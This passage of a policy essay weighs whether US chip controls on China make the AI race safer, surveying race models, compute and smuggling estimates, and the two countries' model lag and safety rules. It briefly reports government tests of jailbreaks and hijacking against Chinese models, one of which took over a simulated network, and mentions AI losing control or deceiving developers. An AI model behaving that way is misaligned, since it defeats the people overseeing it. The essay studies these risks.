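| Gap doubles, enmity doubles | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Gap rises by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |

Denial might increase enmity because a country that has lost access to chips expects worse treatment if the leader wins. But enmity in this model can't go above 1, the level at which a team considers another's victory as bad as a disaster. If the rival is already at that level, denial can't make it more hostile, and any widening of the gap reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues note that a team could hate another enough to prefer a disaster, but they leave that case out.

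The gap in the formula is between the top two teams, so denying chips to China doesn't widen it if both of those teams are American. Denying them could still reduce the danger by removing a competitor, since Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams always increase the danger when teams know each other's capability.

### When the laggard can still win

In the 2013 model, the laggard only threatens to be reckless. The more capable team always wins, so only its precautions matter. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and either can deploy a version it doesn't yet fully understand. A laggard that takes this gamble might win, and might also cause a disaster.

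A lead can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are level. The laggard gambles because it has little other chance of winning, but if it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard would probably lose even by gambling, it waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, in which runners who are far behind give up but those slightly closer may be tempted to cut a corner.

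On this account, denying a rival compute works best when it leaves the rival hopelessly behind, and it may do harm if a hostile rival still has a chance of winning. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, a lead closer to the case where denial may do harm. Stafford and colleagues say that helping either the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead could reduce the risk, but they suspect that reducing enmity would often work better.

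Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a laggard will act recklessly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. The players who fell behind did not simply give up, though governments may behave differently.

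The 2013 formula also depends on the team with the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes winning partly a matter of luck, with a number called decisiveness setting how much a small lead matters. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6, and almost always when it is 30. If decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a team little, so both sides are careful even in a close race and there is less room for denial to improve safety. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier formula, *s* = *g* / *e*.

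Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens when states learn each other's capability. The states may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and rush. In the paper's main example, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Counting a rival's chips could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

Secrecy has its own risks, as the missile race of the 1950s shows. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States built them quickly. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4, the United States had 40.

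### Whether either side would pause

Some newer models are about when a country would choose to stop racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states can each race toward superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win.

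The result depends on how bad the two states think losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all race. In the right-hand column, the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice.

| How bad losing control is, relative to the value of a safe win | Equal capability | Leader well ahead |
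|---|---|---|
| Equally large | Both race | Both race |
| Twice as large | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| Five times as large | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

A clear lead makes the leading state more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but makes the other state less willing, because its best chance is to race while the leader pauses. In the middle row, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent with a clear leader, 15 percent if both states race and zero if both pause. Denying a rival compute to create such a lead would therefore reduce the risk if both states were going to race, but increase it if they would otherwise have trusted each other enough to pause. In the bottom row, the states don't need to trust each other if one has a clear lead.

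These results depend on each state choosing only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The danger in their model depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, the leader can stop at a distance it considers acceptable and wait, while the follower keeps racing to catch up. In between, either pattern is possible.

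This supports one part of Anthropic's argument, since a leader may voluntarily use its lead to be careful, but only if the danger to its own future profits is large enough. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

A leader that slows down alone may also make things worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a leader that accepts a ceiling on risk while its follower keeps racing. If one ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own work causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But in one version of the model, the worldwide chance rises from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower, which hasn't slowed down, can catch up. This is a good argument for restraining the follower too, but either an agreement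 or compute denial could do that.

Chip controls on China would still leave American labs racing one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common rule on how much compute each lab spends on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Most of the difference comes from competition for the commercial prize, which would continue among American labs under chip controls.

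### Sabotage, theft and attack

Most of these models leave out some of a trailing state's options. Supporters of a race to superintelligence believe that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this belief makes racing dangerous, because if an American project could leave China unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop it before it was finished.

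Rivals that fall behind could steal the leader's model weights, carry out a cyberattack, or strike data centers and chip factories. Better security makes theft harder, but a rival that can't keep up by stealing has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend export controls on chips, similar to those on the ingredients of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and argue that these would greatly limit what "rogue actors" could do. Fudenberg and Koh note that the paper also outlines how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Keeping chips from terrorists is compatible with that threat, but keeping them from China could give Chinese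 leaders more reason to carry it out without taking away their means of doing so.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the threat of nuclear retaliation might not deter a state from attacking American data centers, because the state might expect a limited strike to stay limited, and might prefer even a serious risk of war to permanent subjection. Denial does make it harder for China to rush, since a country with fewer chips can't train large models as quickly, but sabotage and theft don't require many chips.

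The best objection to Katzke and Futerman's argument is that the leader may never become unbeatable, because other countries can keep roughly level if AI improves gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept this. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general technological lead, which is closer to what US officials have said the chip rules are for. Their argument therefore applies to chip denial mainly if Chinese leaders think it is part of a plan for military dominance. The paper quotes Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gives Chinese leaders some reason to think so.

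### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Katzke and Futerman think a race is closer to a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but each will settle for a hare if he expects the other to leave.

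In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, reverses the last two numbers, but then holding back would always be best, which contradicts the text.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

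Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for which game it is. Let A be the payoff from developing AGI first, B the payoff from coming second, and c the cost to each country if either accelerates. Let x be the chance that a careful country wins against one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

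If c is larger, mutual caution is also stable, provided that each country expects the other to be careful.

Denial could change B, which is what a country gains from using AGI that someone else developed. Suppose A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.3 and c is 1.5. The left side is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is less than c, so cooperation is possible. If China expects the United States to keep it from using the technology, B might fall to 1. The left side would then be 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which is more than c, and China would want to accelerate whatever the United States did. Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, so their model can't show how an existing lead affects this result.

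*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes that fear of catastrophe helps. It argues that because every country suffers the same catastrophe, its cost cancels out when each decides whether to move first, and that a greater danger then makes reckless racing more likely. This makes sense if each country expects the other to go ahead regardless. Abraham and colleagues reach a different result because two careful countries in their model avoid the cost altogether.

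Katzke and Futerman admit that a country might race even if it took extinction seriously. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. Denying China chips could reduce the 20 percent chance by making superintelligence harder for China to build. But *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so denial could also increase that chance if Chinese leaders saw the policy as part of a race.

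A leader could instead offer the laggard a trade. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is a similar bargain in which chips are offered. Denying the laggard compute may give the leader more to trade, but only if the laggard believes the leader is willing to trade it.

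### What the models leave unmeasured

These models can show which quantities matter, but not what their values are. Nobody knows whether China's enmity is 0.5 or 0.9, or what would count as doubling it. Chinese officials' reactions to the controls may indicate whether enmity has risen, but not by how much.

The gap in the 2013 model is also hard to measure because it depends on more than compute, so even a perfect count of chips wouldn't determine it. If denial left Chinese developers with a tenth of the chips, the gap might become much larger, or it might hardly change if they could compensate with better algorithms or by copying American models.

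Some of the inputs look more precise than they are. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of researchers, and Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The numbers are useful for comparing policies within a model, but they are not forecasts.

Readers can still use these models to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Under the 2013 formula, someone who supports the controls for safety reasons and thinks they have widened the gap by half must believe that enmity has risen by less than half. Under the model by Stafford and colleagues, that person also needs a view on whether China could still win by gambling.

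Most of the models also treat each country as a single player with fixed goals. Roussel and colleagues note that real policy results from many smaller contests, such as US elections. The decision to resume H20 sales in 2025 was partly about rare-earth magnets, and a model of a race to superintelligence would not have predicted it.

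## What measurements show about the effects of chip controls on China

American companies have about six times as much AI compute as Chinese companies can use, and the best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Researchers know the lag between models much better than the compute ratio. Neither figure measures safety, and there is less evidence on how carefully Chinese labs work than on how many chips they have.

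### Counting the chips

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and China would have 4.6 million. It used data from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells chip-industry research. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

CSIS acknowledges that a three-to-one ratio understates the difference in computing power, because many of China's chips are weak. About 1.9 million of them were H20s and similar models. Researchers therefore often convert chips to H100-equivalents, usually by comparing their speed at eight-bit arithmetic, but this measure does not account for the H20's fast memory.

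ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents and adds up four sources of compute:

| Source | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
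| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The first and third rows come mainly from sales figures, and the other two come from simulations that extrapolate from scattered reports. A second ChinaTalk writer, working separately, started from how much compute China's models seemed to need and reached nearly the same total. This agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

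Huawei accounts for most of the Chinese-made compute, with about 1.25 million chips, equivalent to 700,000 H100s at their advertised speed. It is unclear whether the chips reach that speed in practice. Other estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. CSIS projected 1.9 million chips for 2024 and 2025, whereas US officials said Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. These estimates may differ partly in what they count, because a processor isn't usable without memory attached. SemiAnalysis expected that Huawei could make millions of chips in a year but would then run short of high-bandwidth memory.

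*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the main US cloud companies have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. That is 5.7 times China's 2.8 million, though some chips are in both totals because American companies own them and Chinese companies rent them. Without the smuggled and rented chips, China would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the gap would be nearly 12x. Smuggling and renting probably narrow the gap by less than this suggests, since companies that couldn't do either would have bought more H20s or Huawei chips.

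### Smuggled chips

Direct records cover very little of the chip smuggling. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total (C4ADS 2026). Larger figures depend on allegations or inference.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

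- **Diversion.** The researchers listed alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for allegations that might be false, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one probably sold.

The diversion method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI guessed 25 percent, partly from evidence on tax evasion, but thought it could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The list of cases is uncertain too. More than a third of it is chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it audited Megaspeed, and Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

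This estimate is close to those of ChinaTalk and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), whose median was 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China first appeared on November 12, 2026, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). It comes from the firm's paid database, which tracks where AI chips go, and it excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. Nanos and colleagues, who work with the same firm, repeated the figure three weeks later, so the two articles provide only one estimate.

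The second article adds public evidence. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the difference is innocent, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first ships the server. The prices are more suspicious, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at at least about $11 billion in 2026.

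In another case, servers worth $2.5 billion would have needed over 100 megawatts, by Grunewald's account. At a similar rate, $11 billion of servers would draw perhaps half a gigawatt, a third of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The $2.5 billion case also suggests that 1.5 gigawatts is equivalent to at most about 2 million H100s. That is three times Epoch AI's median, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also covers most of 2026, so both estimates could be right.

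Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling worth billions of dollars therefore seems very likely, though nobody knows how many billions.

### Rented chips

Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's total and the least certain. The estimate starts with known projects, such as a data center in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance, and adds an allowance for unknown ones. None of the four major American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute served Chinese firms.

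ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips located abroad for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems wrong, since the chips in a training run mainly need to communicate with each other. China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Chips can also be both smuggled and rented. Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents. The November 2026 rule on rented compute would not affect such an arrangement unless officials could find the servers.

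### How the gap could change by 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It considers two U.S. policies. A transactional policy would let Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. Robust enforcement would stop smuggling, restrict rentals and withdraw H200 licenses.

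Enforcement would raise the gap in 2027 from 6x to 12x. By 2030, the result would also depend on how well China's chip factories did:

| Policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5x | 3x |
| Robust enforcement | 17x | 5x |

If China's chip factories do well, strict enforcement of the chip controls makes a fairly small difference. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory could therefore matter at least as much by 2030 as controls on chips. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between strict and lax enforcement.

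### Converting the gap into time

If the compute used for the largest training runs grows at a steady rate, a gap can be expressed as the time it would take to grow by that much:

months = 12 × log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

At a growth rate of 4.5x a year, a 6x gap equals about 14 months of growth and a 12x gap about 20 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts the rate at 5x a year since 2020, which reduces those figures to about 13 and 18.5 months.

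These figures assume that Chinese labs' training runs are smaller than American ones by the same ratio as the two countries' total compute. China would take longer to reach today's American total, because the computing power of chips sold worldwide grows by only about 2.5x a year. At that rate, a 6x increase would take nearly two years.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The measured lag is shorter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, compares each Chinese model with the American models it matches. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as a US model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier.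 On Epoch AI's index of many tests, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

Some widely reported figures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) cites a Stanford report that put it at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of about 3 percent the lowest on record. But the size of a percentage gap depends on the test, and a test can't show much difference between good models once most of them get nearly everything right. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a public test of graduate-level science, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80.

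Hard cybersecurity tests also show a large gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests

Better algorithms could explain most of the difference between 13 months and seven. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and new methods make each operation three times as useful every year. If Chinese labs have the same methods, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a lab with a sixth of the chips is log 6 / log 15 = 0.66 years behind, or about eight months.

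| Compute gap | Lag from compute growth alone | Lag if methods also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6x | 13 months | 8 months |
| 12x | 18.5 months | 11 months |
| 17x | 21 months | 12.5 months |

The threefold rate is an assumption. With a twofold rate, the lag at 6x would be nine months. At either rate, Chinese labs could be only seven or eight months behind without being unusually efficient. On these figures, even Rhodium Group's largest gap barely reaches the low end of the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

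Concentrating compute may also have helped China. Frontier labs use only part of a country's compute, so China could give one lab more than its usual share. CSIS argued that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 GPUs. Matching the largest runs is getting harder. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, about four-fifths of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips inside China.

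Distilling a stronger model lets a lab benefit from compute that someone else paid for. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee isn't a neutral source, because it wants tougher measures against such extraction. Kimi K3's uneven results provide some independent evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause. A model trained on another model's answers might do well on familiar tasks and worse on unusual ones.

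The 6x gap already includes smuggled and rented chips, so they don't explain the remaining difference. But they explain why the lag is much shorter than one would expect from China's legal purchases and domestic production alone.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls probably slowed Chinese AI, but there is no way to observe how it would have developed without them. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the period since 2023, when the first controls were already in force. Chinese models have not fallen steadily further behind in that time, which could mean that the controls don't work, or that the models would have caught up without them. Chinese companies could also buy the H800, which is nearly equivalent to the banned H100, until October 2023. The serious restriction is therefore only three years old, and some of the models in the comparison were trained on chips bought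 before it.

China's government is responsible for part of the shortage. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the eleven months after Trump approved them. That is less than 3 percent of the computing power already in the country. Attributing the whole compute gap to US policy would therefore overstate the controls' effect.

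### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

China decided to replace foreign chips well before 2022. Its plan to subsidize its chip industry dates from 2014, and its 2015 *Made in China 2025* policy set the goal of largely replacing imported chips in key industries. Gregory Allen, who supported the controls, argues in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* that the United States had no realistic chance of talking China out of this goal, and that Trump's sanctions on ZTE and Huawei had already made China more determined.

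The plan had not produced many AI chips by then. Researchers at CSET reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020, and every purchase of AI chips specified American products. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have since made about half of the AI computing power inside China.

In 2023, China put science policy under a new Communist Party commission. Its leader, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also oversees the group that directs money to "bottleneck technologies". Huawei has reportedly been testing its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. After 2022, Chinese chipmakers also gained customers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best products. It's hard to say how much of this the October 2022 controls caused, because Huawei had been under separate US restrictions since 2019.

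The controls also hurt some Chinese chip designers. Allen thought that Biren and Cambricon were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia in design before October 2022, when they lost access to advanced factories abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Biren has sold about 12,000 AI chips, equivalent to 2,300 H100s. Memory shortages have also limited Huawei. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips but made them harder to manufacture, and nobody has shown which effect was larger.

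Chinese executives and officials give differing accounts of the controls' effects. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Officials usually say that the controls will only make China more self-reliant. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was closer to the officials' view in 2025, when he said that his company could make up for weaker chips by linking many together. DeepSeek, which buys chips, has reason to complain about a shortage, while Huawei, which sells them, has reason to play it down, and officials want Washington to think the controls are pointless.

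Chinese companies' behavior is better evidence. They have kept renting Nvidia chips abroad and paying smugglers' prices for them, so they evidently don't consider Huawei's chips an equal substitute. Chinese officials have limited legal purchases of Nvidia chips anyway, which suggests they are willing to accept slower AI progress now to build the domestic chip industry.

### Safety testing and safeguards in Chinese labs

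Anthropic found that few Chinese labs publish safety evaluations. For example, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 was good at coding but gave no results on the model's safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking.

CAISI's own tests of GLM-5.2 had mixed results:

- It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards.
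- It never refused to build working attacks on software when the task didn't sound malicious.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.
- None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, though it gave way to custom-made attacks sooner than American models did.

Kimi K3's safeguards were worse, and it attempted every attack in the joint British and American tests. In one of ten tries, it took over an entire simulated company network, though the network had no active defenders.

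CAISI has a stake in the comparison, since part of its job, according to its parent agency NIST, is to help secure "American leadership in AI". Bias is less of a worry because CAISI praised some of GLM-5.2's defenses and the British institute took part in the Kimi tests. The small number of tests is a bigger problem. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

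The tests also compared the models under slightly different conditions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters on. This is fair because anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights and run the model without filters. Users can also remove the refusals that Z.ai trained into it, so the release of the weights matters more for a determined attacker than how often the model refuses.

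All of these tests are about misuse or security. They don't show whether Z.ai or Moonshot would notice that a model was deceiving its developers, or would delay a release because of it. The size of a lab's lag doesn't show this either, since a lab that is behind may or may not be careful.

### Whether scarce compute makes Chinese labs less safe

A lab that is short of chips could plausibly spend less on testing, but I expect the effect to be small, because testing a model usually takes far less compute than training it. The United States put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, so the company has faced tighter restrictions than most Chinese labs, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted misuse better than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. One company is weak evidence, but Z.ai's safeguards seem to have depended more on its own choices than on how many chips it could buy.

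Scarcity is more likely to affect the release of weights. A lab without enough chips to serve users around the world can still reach them by letting other companies run its model. If this is an important motive, the controls have encouraged a practice that makes misuse harder to prevent. But the House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a state-supported Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. Open release also attracts developers and publicity, which a new company needs whether or not it has enough chips. No study has separated these motives.

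Scarcity also makes distillation more attractive, and a lab that copies another model's abilities doesn't necessarily copy its safeguards.

Despite these drawbacks, the controls may delay the point at which anyone can download a dangerous model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that this lag leaves defenders little time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards (study summarized in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). If the table above is roughly right, raising the compute gap from 6x to 12x would give defenders about three more months. This estimate assumes that Chinese labs couldn't make up the difference by distilling American models, and that no American company released the weights of an equally capable model first.

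## Whether the United States restrains its own developers as it restrains China

The US government restrains Chinese AI developers by law but mostly asks American ones to restrain themselves. As of early December 2026, no federal rule requires an American company to test a powerful model, report a large training run or slow down. The safety case for denying China chips depends on American labs using their lead to be careful, so the lack of such rules is a serious problem for it.

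Amodei made that case to ChinaTalk in February 2025. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. He favored gaining that lead by holding China back with export controls rather than by speeding up American development, because speeding up leaves less time for care. He admitted that the plan might not work.

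He expected more from American labs than from an agreement with China because Congress can put all American companies under the same law, so that none of them loses by being careful, while no authority can do the same for both countries. This reasoning holds only if Congress passes such a law.

### The federal reporting duty and its repeal

The White House's October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI bound American developers whose training runs exceeded its compute threshold. President Biden did not need a new law because the Defense Production Act of 1950 already let him demand information from industry.

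Trump revoked Biden's order, the compute rule that applied to American developers, on his first day in office. Three days later he told officials to end all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). But he kept the 2022 and 2023 chip controls, which applied to China.

The administration explained its approach that July in *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. Klare quotes its statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must remove unnecessary regulatory barriers. The plan mainly instructed federal agencies. It put no safety duty on developers, so it set no compute threshold above which one would apply.

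### State laws and the attempts to override them

California and New York have done more than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the compute threshold from Biden's order. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on chips. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use or how fast it may work.

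In 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. K-12 Dive reports that opponents argued the moratorium would endanger children online, so the vote wasn't a clear endorsement of rules on catastrophic risk.

After an executive order on a national AI policy, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The White House (2026) has also proposed a national framework, which Congress would have to enact.

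In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would deal directly with American developers. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from that week that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily suspend some state laws. OpenAI published its own plan the same week. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI wanted Congress to turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Such a law could extend the state duties nationwide or replace them with weaker ones.

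Congress is also considering three chip bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They would tighten controls on what other countries can get, but none would restrain an American lab's training runs.

### The executive order that Trump postponed

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. This led some of Trump's allies to look for ways to get such models to trusted security experts early. The White House drafted an order under which developers could show their most capable models to the government before release, and invited technology executives to a signing on May 21.

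Trump called off the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wouldn't let anything "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The China race was the reason he gave in public, but it may not have been the only one. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't attend. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes overnight lobbying by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted."

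Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order. Lennett found that the new version cut the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Like the draft, the order is voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing how well they can hack. The decision doesn't take into account compute or the risk of losing control of a model. The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license for new models.

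Later that month, however, the Commerce Department issued a binding order requiring Anthropic, an American lab, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

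- The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

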